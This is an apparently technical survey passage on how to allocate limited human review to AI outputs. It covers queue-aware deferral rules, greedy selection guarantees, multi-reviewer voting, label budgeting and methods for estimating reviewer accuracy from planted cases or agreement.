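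The constant $\beta$ balances two losses. Compared with an ideal policy, the extra loss per period from posts that nobody reviews is at most about $w/\beta$, where $w$ is the longest stretch of time over which the ideal policy can pool reviewer time without delay. The loss from waiting is at most $K\beta\ell_{\max}$, up to constants, where $K$ is the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest lifetime. Setting $\beta=1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$ makes both bounds grow as $\sqrt{\ell_{\max}}$. If $\ell_{\max}$ is 100 times as large, the combined bound is about 10 times as large, while the extra loss of a fixed rule can be 100 times as large. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic policy in a broad class can avoid growth of order $\sqrt{\ell_{\max}}$.

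The discussion so far assumes the system knows how harmful each type is on average. If it has to learn this from reviews, the usual approach is to be optimistic and use the largest plausible value of $r_k$. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which this fails. Half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but text posts have lifetimes 96 times as long. Reviewing a text post can prevent so much more loss that the queue of texts is always longer, and reviewers almost certainly never see a video. With no labels for videos, the system estimates their average harm as zero and keeps them all.

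The optimistic rule includes the benefit of a review to the post itself but not the benefit of the label to later posts. Lykouris and Weng add a second queue that holds one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. A post can enter this queue only if the data so far don't settle whether posts of its type are harmful on average. This takes little reviewer time, and the extra loss from learning shrinks towards zero as the stream gets longer.

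### A cut-off that depends on the backlog

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a group at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm directly calculates the cost of a place in the queue for expert review. In each round, a language model answers a query and reports one of $K$ confidence levels. The system then either returns the answer or queues the query for experts, who the group assumes are always correct. A wrong answer costs $c_e$, an expert review costs $c_{\exp}$, and each waiting query costs $c_{\text{hold}}$ per round.

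Let $b$ be the number of queries already waiting in round $t$, and let $V_{t+1}$ be the lowest expected cost from the next round onwards. The marginal cost of deferral is

$$M_t(b)=c_{\exp}+\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}\mid\text{defer}]-\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}\mid\text{answer}].$$

If answers at confidence level $j$ are right with probability $h_j$, returning one has an expected cost of $c_e(1-h_j)$. The best policy defers when this exceeds $M_t(b)$, or equivalently when

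$$h_j\ <\ 1-\frac{M_t(b)}{c_e}.$$

A computer can find $M_t(b)$ by working backwards from the last round. For the last round itself there is a simple formula. If the experts finish one review per round with probability $\mu$, the new query adds an expected holding cost of $c_{\text{hold}}(b+1-\mu)/\mu$. The KTH experiments used $c_e=1$, $c_{\exp}=0.25$, $c_{\text{hold}}=0.03$ and $\mu=0.35$, which gives these cut-offs:

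| Queries already waiting | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer if accuracy is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

An answer that is right 60% of the time goes to an expert if at most one query is waiting, and straight to the user otherwise. In earlier rounds the cut-offs can only be lower, because sending a query to an expert may also delay queries that haven't arrived yet. If the experts could always finish a review before the next query arrived, the cut-off would be 0.75 in every round.

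### Why KL-PBD assumes the worst

The accuracies $h_j$ are unknown at first, and the system gets a label only when an expert finishes a review. Relying on the average so far is risky. Suppose the language model is right half the time at some confidence level, but the first three answers that experts check happen to be correct, which has a probability of 1/8. The average is then 100%, so the system stops deferring at that level and gets no more labels that could correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low does less damage, because the system keeps deferring and the new labels correct it.

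The KTH algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of each accuracy. After $N$ reviews at one level with an average of $\hat h$, it takes the lowest accuracy $q$ that satisfies

$$N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h,q)\ \le\ \log T+\log\log T,$$

where $\mathrm{kl}$ is the relative entropy, which measures how poorly an accuracy of $q$ would explain the results, and $T$ is the number of rounds. For $T=100{,}000$, three correct answers out of three give an estimate of only 0.01. To reach 0.69, the level would need 39 correct answers in a row. The algorithm then applies the backlog rule as if these estimates were the true accuracies. Like the optimism of Lykouris and Weng, this favours review when in doubt, since a low estimate of the model's accuracy is a high estimate of what review would gain.

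Selective feedback is a problem even without a queue. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, by Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, studies a system that can either pay an expert for the correct label or guess and receive no feedback. One of the paper's algorithms uses expert-labelled queries to learn the region each class occupies. It is meant for streams whose length is at least exponential in the number of features, which rules out text representations with hundreds of features.

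### What the regret bounds say about KL-PBD

How fast KL-PBD's regret grows depends on how close the accuracies are to the cut-offs. If each accuracy is either exactly at a cut-off or at least $\gamma$ away from it, the regret grows no faster than $K\log T/\gamma$. With no such gap, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$, so the regret per query still falls towards zero as the stream gets longer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* also proves lower bounds showing that no algorithm can improve much on these rates.

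However, the constants are large. With the costs above, 21 confidence levels, room for eight queries in the queue and 100,000 rounds, the worst-case bound is about 22,800, or 0.23 per query, which is nearly the cost of having an expert review every query. The rates show that the algorithm learns about as efficiently as possible in the long run, but an organisation with 100,000 queries would have to rely on experiments.

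The KTH group ran these on two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and NuminaMath, and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Two small Qwen language models answered each question 20 times, and the group used the share of answers that agreed as the confidence level. A query arrived in every round, so the experts could review at most about 35% of the queries.

Agreement was a good guide to accuracy on the mathematics problems, where a simple policy that treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right did about as well as KL-PBD. It was a poor guide on the medical questions. When all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. The simple policy had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant of KL-PBD, on these questions. An organisation that has checked its model's confidence scores on its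 own cases may therefore gain little from relearning their accuracy online.

KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six combinations of dataset and model, up to four times lower than KL-PBD's, so the original algorithm seems to be more pessimistic than necessary. Dropping the pessimism entirely and using plain averages caused the failure described above, in which the system stops collecting the labels that would correct it.

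In a separate test on the medical questions, taking the queue into account greatly reduced regret when experts were slow, but gave no benefit when they finished every review before the next query arrived. All of these tests used the answer key in place of real experts, and the simulated experts never returned a wrong label, grew tired, or slowed down as the queue got longer.

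## Does one review change the value of another?

Ranking and greedy selection can choose different cases when reviews interact. Ranking sorts the cases once by expected gain, which is exact if reviews don't interact. If they do, the sorted list can be wrong from the second case onwards. Retraining makes reviews interact, and so does fatigue, because a tired reviewer makes more mistakes. Reviews can also interact when the model is fixed and nobody gets tired, and the simplest example is two people checking the same output.

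### Several reviewers on one case

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right with probability 0.70 on some case. Each reviewer is right with probability 0.80, independently of the other reviewers. The organisation follows the majority of the reviewers and tosses a coin if they split evenly.

One reviewer raises the accuracy to 0.80. Two reviewers are both right with probability 0.64 and split with probability 0.32. The coin picks the right answer in half of the splits, so the accuracy is still $0.64+0.16=0.80$. The second reviewer adds nothing because agreement leaves the decision unchanged, and when two equally good reviewers disagree, following the first is no more accurate than flipping the coin. With three reviewers, the majority is right with probability $0.512+0.384=0.896$.

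This reduces the greedy algorithm's guarantee to zero. Suppose the starting set in the definition of the submodularity ratio contains the first review, and the added group contains the second and third. Each of these adds 0 alone, but together they add 0.096, so $\gamma=0$ and the guaranteed fraction $1-e^{-\gamma}$ is also 0. With ten such cases and 30 reviews, the greedy algorithm assigns one reviewer to each case and then stops, because no single additional review has a positive gain. This leaves 20 reviews unused and gives an average of 8 right decisions, compared with 8.96 for three reviewers per case.

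One fix is to treat the second and third reviews as one item. Two extra votes change the majority only if both go against the first. They correct a wrong first vote with probability $0.2\times0.64=0.128$ and overturn a right one with probability $0.8\times0.04=0.032$, so the pair gains 0.096, or 0.048 per review. The next pair adds 0.046 and the pair after that adds 0.025. Since the items now differ in size, the algorithm should compare gains per review, and the knapsack problem described earlier can return when the budget is nearly used up. Sometimes the first three reviews should form one item. If the model were right with probability 0.78, the first review would add only 0.02, but three together would add 0.116, or about 0.039 each.

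Another repair is to combine the votes with the model's probability. Under Bayes' rule, a model that is right 70% of the time adds $\log(0.70/0.30)\approx0.85$ to the log-odds of its answer, and each reviewer adds $\log(0.80/0.20)\approx1.39$ to the log-odds of theirs. If two reviewers split, their votes cancel and the model's answer breaks the tie instead of a coin flip. The accuracy with two reviewers is then $0.64+0.32\times0.70=0.864$, so the second reviewer adds 0.064. This assumes that the model's probability is accurate and that the model's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors.

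| Reviewers | Majority vote, model right 70% | Weighed votes, model right 70% | Weighed votes, model right 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.928 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.944 |
| 4 | 0.896 | 0.927 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.968 |

The problem returns in the last column, where the model is right 90% of the time. A single reviewer can't outweigh the model, so the first review adds 0, while the first two together add 0.028. $\gamma$ is 0 again, and the greedy algorithm never sends the case to a reviewer. Under ordinary deferral that would be correct, because replacing the model's answer with one reviewer's would lower the accuracy to 0.80. But two reviewers would still help if their votes were combined with the model's answer. Weighing the votes therefore works best where the model is unsure, and cases where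 the model is confident still need bundles of reviews.

*Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (Chen, Lin and Zhou, 2014) reports the same problem when nobody knows in advance how hard each case is. In the paper's model, a share $\theta$ of a large crowd would label a case positive, and the correct label is the one that most of the crowd would choose. Every value of $\theta$ is equally likely at first. After one positive label, the probability that the case is positive is 3/4. A second label is positive with probability 2/3, which raises the probability that the case is positive to 7/8, and negative with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The expected change in accuracy from the second label is $\tfrac23\times\tfrac18-\tfrac13\times\tfrac14=0$.

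Chen, Lin and Zhou prove that a greedy policy that breaks ties by taking the first case on the list labels each case once and then spends the rest of the budget on the first case, however large the budget is. Their own policy ranks cases by the better of the next label's two possible results instead of the average. A case with one label then scores 1/8, a case with two agreeing labels 1/16 and a case with two conflicting labels 3/16. Every case keeps a positive score, and they prove that accuracy approaches 100% as the budget grows without limit. The proof gives no guarantee for a fixed budget, though the policy beat existing policies in their experiments.

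All these calculations depend on reviewers being independent and right more than half the time, the conditions of Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each reviewer is right only 40% of the time on a misleading case, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

### One review that reveals a shared fault

A review can also change what an organisation knows about cases that nobody has checked. Suppose a bank's chatbot writes its answers from three templates. If a template is faulty, every answer based on it is wrong, and checking any one of them lets staff correct the rest.

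| Template | Answers waiting | Probability of a fault | Expected corrections from one check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |

There is time for two checks. Ranking answers by their probability of error never picks template 1, so it corrects at most 8 answers on average. Ranking them once by expected corrections puts all 40 answers from template 1 at the top, so both checks go to that template and the expected total is also 8. The greedy algorithm recomputes the expected corrections after the first check. A second check on template 1 would add none, so the algorithm picks template 2 next, which brings the expected total to 13.

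Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give the general condition under which this works. Let $\psi$ be a record of the cases that people have reviewed and what they found. The expected gain from reviewing case $i$ next is

$$\Delta(i\mid\psi)=\mathbb{E}\big[F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\mid\psi\big],$$

where $S$ is the set of reviewed cases and the value $F$ now also depends on the hidden faults. The problem is adaptive submodular if

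$$\Delta(i\mid\psi)\ \ge\ \Delta(i\mid\psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains everything in $\psi$ and possibly more. In words, no finding can ever raise the expected gain from a case. If no review has a negative expected gain either, the adaptive greedy policy, which always reviews the case with the largest current $\Delta$, attains at least $1-1/e$ of the value of the best policy. The best policy may also react to each finding.

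A weaker guarantee holds when the gains are only roughly estimated. If each case the policy picks has a true gain of at least $1/\alpha$ times the largest available, Golovin and Krause prove that the policy achieves at least a fraction $1-e^{-1/\alpha}$ of the best policy's expected value, which is 39% at $\alpha=2$. Unlike the bound of Qian and colleagues for errors in the values of whole sets, this fraction doesn't fall as the budget grows, because the error is a share of a single gain.

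Adaptive submodularity fails when one finding makes another review more useful. Suppose exactly one of four data feeds is corrupt, each is equally likely to be corrupt, and finding the corrupt one averts a loss of 1. The expected gain from checking any feed is initially 1/4. For each unchecked feed, it rises to 1/3 after one check finds a clean feed, 1/2 after two, and 1 after three.

Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, measure such failures with an adaptive version of the submodularity ratio. For a policy $\pi$, it compares the gains that the cases have now, weighted by the probability that the policy will review them, with what the policy gains in total:

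$$\gamma_{\text{ad}}=\min_{\psi,\,\pi}\ \frac{\sum_i \Pr(\pi\text{ reviews }i\mid\psi)\,\Delta(i\mid\psi)}{\Delta(\pi\mid\psi)} .$$

The minimum is over all policies within the budget and all records that can arise. A greedy policy that uses as many reviews as the best policy attains at least a fraction $1-e^{-\gamma_{\text{ad}}}$ of the best policy's value.

In the example, one policy checks feeds one at a time until it finds the corrupt one. It makes the first check with probability 1, the second with 3/4, the third with 1/2 and the fourth with 1/4. Each feed has a gain of 1/4 at the start, so the numerator is $\tfrac14\,(1+\tfrac34+\tfrac12+\tfrac14)=0.625$. The policy always finds the fault, so the denominator is 1 and $\gamma_{\text{ad}}$ is at most 0.625. With $k$ feeds the same calculation gives $(k+1)/(2k)$. The example comes from Fujii and Sakaue, who state it in terms of advertisements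 and customers and prove that the ratio can't be lower than $(k+1)/(2k)$ in a broad class of such problems. The guarantee is therefore 46% for four feeds and at least 39% for any number.

A fixed list performs worse here than a policy that reacts to what reviewers find. Suppose there are also four unrelated cases, each with a gain of 0.2, and time for four reviews. The best fixed list contains the four feeds and averts a loss of 1. The adaptive greedy policy also starts with the feeds, but once it finds the corrupt one, it spends the remaining reviews on the unrelated cases. It has an average of 1.5 reviews left at that point, so it averts an average loss of 1.3. In the advertising version of the feeds problem, Fujii and Sakaue prove that the best fixed list always attains more than half the value of the best adaptive policy. An organisation that can only update its queue once a day may therefore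 avert much less loss than one that can adapt after each review, but the shortfall is bounded.

There is no such limit when a review is useful only for what it reveals. Suppose one of 1,000 answers contains a severe error, and a change log identifies it. Reading the log corrects nothing, so its immediate gain is 0. With two reviews, the greedy policy skips the log, checks two answers and finds the error with probability 0.002. Reading the log and then checking the answer it identifies would find the error every time. Golovin and Krause show that without adaptive submodularity, no polynomial-time algorithm for $n$ items can guarantee a fraction of even $1/n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best value, for any $\varepsilon>0$. This holds unless the polynomial hierarchy (a series of problem classes above NP) collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt. An organisation that knows such a log exists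 can still find the error by reading it first.

### Reviews that correct an estimate

In some organisations, reviewers supply labels to correct an overall estimate, such as a language model's prediction of average customer satisfaction, rather than correcting individual outputs. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide a budget of human labels among many such estimates.

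For each question, people answer on $n$ occasions and the model predicts those same answers. The model also predicts answers for a much larger group. The estimate is

$$\text{human mean}+\lambda\,\big(\text{model's mean for the large group}-\text{model's mean for the labelled people}\big).$$

If the model predicts higher answers for the labelled people than for the large group, the labelled people are probably not typical, and the correction lowers the estimate. The coefficient $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the correction. With a very large group and the best $\lambda$, the variance of the estimate is $A/n$, where $A$ is the variance of the difference between the human answer and $\lambda$ times the model's answer. $A$ is small if people mostly agree or if the model predicts their differences well.

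Let question $q$ have importance $w_q$. The task is to minimise $\sum_q w_qA_q/n_q$ with a limited number of labels. One more label on question $q$ lowers the total by

$$w_q\Big(\frac{A_q}{n_q}-\frac{A_q}{n_q+1}\Big)=\frac{w_qA_q}{n_q(n_q+1)} .$$

This gain shrinks with every label on the same question and doesn't depend on the labels for other questions. If all labels cost the same and the variances are known, the greedy algorithm is therefore exact. The best total for a given budget comes from the largest gains across all questions, and because each question's gains are in decreasing order, the greedy algorithm reaches them without skipping any. A second reviewer is also useful here, unlike in the majority vote, because a second label halves the variance.

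The result is close to a rule Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, under which the number of labels on question $q$ is proportional to $\sqrt{w_qA_q/c_q}$ if each label costs $c_q$. With two equally important questions, $A_1=4$, $A_2=1$ and 30 labels at equal cost, the best split is 20 and 10, which gives a total variance of 0.30. An equal split gives 0.33, only about 11% more, even though one question has four times the variance of the other.

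In practice the variances are unknown, and the only evidence about them comes from the same labels that improve the estimates. If the first three people give the same answer, the estimated variance is 0 and a plain greedy rule would neglect the question. Ye and colleagues therefore replace each estimated variance with an upper confidence bound, which is high for questions with few labels. They prove that with a budget of $B$, the regret is at most of order $\log B/B^2$. The best possible total falls as $1/B$, so the relative loss from not knowing the variances shrinks towards zero as the budget grows. Their experiments used a less cautious bound, which the theorem does not cover.

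In a simulation with 100 questions and 2,000 labels, the method's variance objective was 3.4% above that of an allocation based on the true variances, compared with 36.4% for an equal split. The simulation made the questions differ a lot. The real test used 68 survey questions, with GPT-4.1-mini predicting how each respondent would answer. The table gives the total squared error over the 68 questions.

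| Labels | True variances known | Learned allocation | Equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.455 | 0.508 | 0.503 |
| 2,000 | 0.229 | 0.245 | 0.252 |
| 3,000 | 0.152 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| 4,000 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.124 |

The learned allocation had a slightly larger error than the equal split until the budget reached about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. From 2,000 labels on, it needed 2.5% to 4.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. Even perfect knowledge of the variances would have lowered the error by only about 9%. The largest variance was ten times the smallest, but labels are allocated in proportion to the square root of the variance, so the number of labels per question differs by only about a factor of three.

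The shortfall at small budgets came mainly from the 25 yes-or-no questions. When the first answers to one of these were nearly all the same, its estimated variance fell, and the method assigned later labels to other questions while the estimate was still poor. An organisation with fewer than about 20 labels per question and no strong reason to favour some of them should probably split the labels equally. Differences in importance and cost can justify an unequal split. In scenarios where Ye and colleagues made importance, cost and variance differ together, the method's error was up to 40% lower than with an equal split.

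A related choice is between more items and more ratings of each item. Suppose $N$ items each receive $K$ ratings. If the items' true scores have variance $\sigma_I^2$ and independent ratings of one item have variance $\sigma_R^2$, the overall mean has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{NK}.$$

For a fixed number of ratings $NK$, the second term is constant and the first is smallest when $K=1$, so it's best to rate as many items as possible, once each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly reports that, for rankings based on human ratings, studies that rated $n$ documents once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many twice.

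*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports nearly the opposite for comparisons between two AI models. With a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer per item. The choice of measure probably explains some of the difference. The formula above is for a plain average, but a measure that depends on how people's answers to one item are distributed needs several answers to that item.

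Reviews also interact when the same person does many of them. A lenient rater is lenient on every item, so adding items doesn't average out the leniency. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for this and finds that reliable comparisons then need more raters. For one error measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic comments.

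### How much effort to put into one case

So far a review has been all or nothing, but a reviewer can also skim a case or study it closely. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. A draft contains an error with probability $q$, and a reviewer who checks for $V$ minutes finds an existing error with probability $1-e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find one. Repairing an error takes $R$ minutes, and missing it costs $c$ minutes later. The expected total is

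$$V+q\big(1-e^{-V/\kappa}\big)R+q\,e^{-V/\kappa}c .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$V^*=\kappa\log\frac{q}{q^\dagger},\qquad q^\dagger=\frac{\kappa}{c-R},$$

if $q$ is above $q^\dagger$, and no checking otherwise. With $\kappa=5$, $R=10$ and $c=600$, drafts with an error probability below about 0.85% aren't worth checking. Every draft that the reviewer does check ends up with the same remaining probability of an undetected error, $q^\dagger$.

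The same reasoning applies to a fixed number of minutes. A reviewer finds less with each extra minute on a case, so it is optimal to give every minute to the case with the largest remaining risk. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes for two drafts with error probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and $\kappa=5$. The best split is about 8.5 minutes on the riskier draft and 1.5 on the other, which leaves 0.147 undetected errors on average. Spending five minutes on each would leave 0.184, and spending all ten on the riskier draft would leave 0.154.

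In October 2026, Lijo tested part of this model on AI reviewers. Each draft gave three financial figures for each of three companies, and the experiment seeded some drafts with one wrong figure. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. With 25 faulty drafts at each level of effort, it caught these shares of the errors:

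| Lookups allowed | Errors caught | Errors caught by nine lookups, if spread over faulty drafts at this rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | none |
| 1 | 32% | 2.9 (nine drafts) |
| 3 | 48% | 1.4 (three drafts) |
| 9 | 100% | 1.0 (one draft) |

At these rates, spreading lookups across more drafts clearly beats making more lookups in each draft. The first lookup was the most useful because the reviewer tended to start with a suspicious figure. That lookup found the faulty line about twice as often as a random one would. Each later lookup caught about another 8 or 9% of the errors, with no sign of the steady decline that the search model predicts. An exponential curve fitted the results somewhat better than a straight line, but 25 drafts per level are too few to determine the shape.

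When the reviewer could choose how many lookups to make, it rarely did a partial check. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of nine lookups was worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5%. In 96% of 120 reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, and it switched from none to nine between stated error rates of 2% and 5%. If reviewers behave like this, the organisation only has to choose which cases to check in full, and an ordinary ranking is enough. The stated error rate also has to be right. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were faulty and the true rate was 30%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

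As Lijo points out, the experiment doesn't measure people. People may also get faster with practice on related cases. *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) cites a 2009 study of people who judged whether documents were relevant to a search topic. Their median time per document was 15 seconds when they judged 8 documents on a topic and 9 seconds when they judged 128. The first review on a new topic therefore speeds up later ones on that topic, a benefit that a ranking of separate cases leaves out.

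## Do the guarantees survive reviewers who make errors?

Reviewer error alone doesn't break the guarantee for ranking, because the expected gain $g_i=M_i-H_i$ already subtracts the reviewer's expected loss. If an organisation knows $H_i$ for every case and these values never change, choosing the cases with the $k$ largest positive gains is still exactly optimal. The distorted greedy algorithm also treats reviewer errors as a known loss. Problems arise when the organisation has to estimate these errors, and they get worse when the errors depend on how many cases people review or on the model output they see.

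### The break-even rule

An optimal ranking can still gain very little, so it helps to know how good reviewers must be for review to raise accuracy at all. Take any fixed set of reviewed cases that makes up a share $s$ of the total. Suppose the model would be right on a share $m_S$ of them and the reviewers are right on a share $a_S$. Nothing changes outside the set, so review changes the accuracy of the whole system by

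$$s\,(a_S-m_S).$$

Review raises accuracy if and only if reviewers are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. A reviewer who is more accurate overall can still be less accurate on those cases. For example, a reviewer might be right on 95% of all cases and the model on 90%, but on the hard cases that the router selects, the reviewer might be right on 65% and the model on 70%. Sending those cases to the reviewer would then lower the system's accuracy.

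The river study checked this rule by simulation. On the days that the learned estimator of Yu and colleagues sent to review, the classifier was right 93.05% of the time, so the predicted break-even accuracy for a reviewer is also 93.05%. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered the system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Interpolating linearly between those two results gives a break-even accuracy of about 93.0%.

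The classifier was slightly more accurate on the reviewed days than on the others because the estimator was minimising cost, and missed warm days cost far more than false alarms. The published costs imply that the estimator sent all of the roughly 30 missed warm days to review but only about 7 of the 58 false alarms. A reviewer far below the break-even accuracy can therefore still save money. One who was right only 70% of the time lowered the average daily cost from about 2.63 to 1.99, although accuracy fell to about 0.83. When errors differ in severity, the comparison has to use average loss, including the price of review.

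Even then, review may do no better than having no reviews. The study's best policy with no reviews cost 0.596 a day, and the costs imply that the reviewer would have to be right about 99.4% of the time for the learned estimator's reviews to match that.

A set of cases can also pass the break-even test when some of them shouldn't be reviewed. In the six-case example, cases A to D pass as a group, although the reviewer is worse than the model on case D.

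### Estimated gains and the 2kε bound

In practice an organisation has only estimates $\hat g_i$ of the gains. Suppose that every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true gain. Let $\hat S$ be the set of at most $k$ cases with the largest positive estimates, and let $S^*$ be the best set. Then

$$\sum_{i\in\hat S} g_i\ \ge\ \sum_{i\in\hat S}\hat g_i-k\varepsilon\ \ge\ \sum_{i\in S^*}\hat g_i-k\varepsilon\ \ge\ \sum_{i\in S^*} g_i-2k\varepsilon .$$

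The first and last steps hold because each set contains at most $k$ cases and each estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The middle step holds because no allowed set has a larger total estimated gain than $\hat S$. Ranking by estimated gain therefore loses at most $2k\varepsilon$.

The loss can be that large. Suppose $k$ cases have a true gain of 0.20, another $k$ have a true gain of 0.10, and every estimate is 0.15. An unlucky tie-break picks the second group and loses 0.10 per review, which is $2\varepsilon$.

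This guarantee is less sensitive to estimation errors than the one Qian and colleagues proved for greedy selection with estimated values, because the possible loss per review doesn't grow with the budget. The actual loss is often smaller than the guarantee allows, since a case can displace a better one only if their true gains are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. In the six-case example, the second-best gain is 0.23 and the third-best is 0.05, so estimates off by less than 0.09 still lead to the right two cases.

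However, the total estimated gain of the chosen cases tends to exceed the actual gain, by up to $k\varepsilon$, because cases with estimates that are too high are more likely to reach the top of the list.

The error in an estimated gain combines the errors in the estimates for the model and the reviewer. If the first is off by up to 0.02 and the second by up to 0.03, then $\varepsilon=0.05$. For a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, checking 100 decisions gives an accuracy estimate with a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points, roughly the difference between 0.90 and the river study's break-even value, takes about 380 checked decisions. These counts are for estimating one average, but the ranking needs the reviewer's accuracy on each kind of case.

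### Checking reviewers with planted cases and later outcomes

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's accuracy is to plant cases with known answers among the live ones. Airport security does this routinely by adding simulated threats to X-ray images of luggage. However, planted cases use up reviewer time. In one experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images, a third of the images had known answers.

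That experiment also shows that planted cases can change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked 290 users to identify blasts, a type of cancerous cell, in images of white blood cells. Blasts made up 20% of the live images (those without known answers) in every group. They made up either 20% or 50% of the planted images, on which users received feedback. When blasts made up 20% of the planted images, users who gave yes-or-no answers missed between 35% and 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50%, users missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the live images were the same.

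An organisation should therefore record misses and false alarms separately, since a single accuracy figure depends on the mix of cases. Under the river costs, an expert who errs 10% of the time on both warm and cool days has an expected cost of 2.27 on a day with a 10% chance of being warm. An expert who misses 40% of warm days and raises false alarms on 7% of cool ones has about the same accuracy on such days but an expected cost of 5.19.

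Later outcomes can supply the right answers without planted cases, but they take time to arrive and are incomplete. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,069,566 women screened for breast cancer in England. Screening detected 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 came to light through symptoms within three years. A screening programme that measured its readers this way would have to wait three years for a full result. The researchers also had to assume that women with no later record of cancer didn't have it, which would be wrong for some who had moved abroad.

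### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If several people label the same cases, an organisation can estimate their accuracy without knowing any correct answers. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, originally developed for clinicians who disagreed about patients. It gives each reviewer a table of error probabilities and assumes that reviewers err independently among cases with the same correct label. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the labels, uses it to estimate each reviewer's error probabilities, revises the labels using those probabilities, and repeats.

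EM can settle on a poor solution, so *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) starts it from a separate estimate and proves that the result converges at the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) shows that a version of EM also estimates the reviewers' abilities accurately.

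With two equally common labels, there is a formula simple enough to use by hand. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, write reviewer $i$'s probability of being right as $(1+\theta_i)/2$, so $\theta_i$ is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of cases on which reviewers $i$ and $j$ agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, $C_{ij}=\theta_i\theta_j$, and for any three reviewers

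$$\theta_k^2=\frac{C_{ik}\,C_{jk}}{C_{ij}} .$$

Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then $C_{12}=0.48$, $C_{13}=0.32$ and $C_{23}=0.24$, so $\theta_1^2=0.48\times0.32/0.24=0.64$. Reviewer 1 is right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% and 70% for reviewers 2 and 3.

The method needs at least three reviewers whose accuracy differs from chance. Two aren't enough, because $C_{12}=0.48$ fits accuracies of 90% and 80% as well as it fits two accuracies of about 85%. The method also has to assume that reviewers are right more often than wrong on average, because replacing every reviewer's accuracy $p$ with $1-p$ leaves their agreement unchanged.

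Getting enough overlap between reviewers is a practical obstacle. If each reviewer labels a random share $\alpha$ of the cases, the number of cases needed for a given precision grows as $1/\alpha^2$. If all reviewers have the same $\theta$, it also grows as $1/\theta^4$, so the bound is 256 times as large for reviewers who are right 60% of the time as for those who are right 90% of the time. Bonald and Combes prove that no other method can do much better. A deferral system normally sends each case to one person, which leaves no overlap, so the organisation would have to spend part of its review budget on second opinions.

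### Why shared errors defeat agreement

Using the model as one of the three raters saves money, since it has already answered every case, but it can lead to serious errors if reviewers see the model's answer. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time. Anna copies its answer half of the time and otherwise decides for herself, with 90% accuracy. Ben never sees the model's answer and is right 90% of the time.

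| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate from agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 80% | 90% |
| Anna | 85% | 96% |
| Ben | 90% | 80% |

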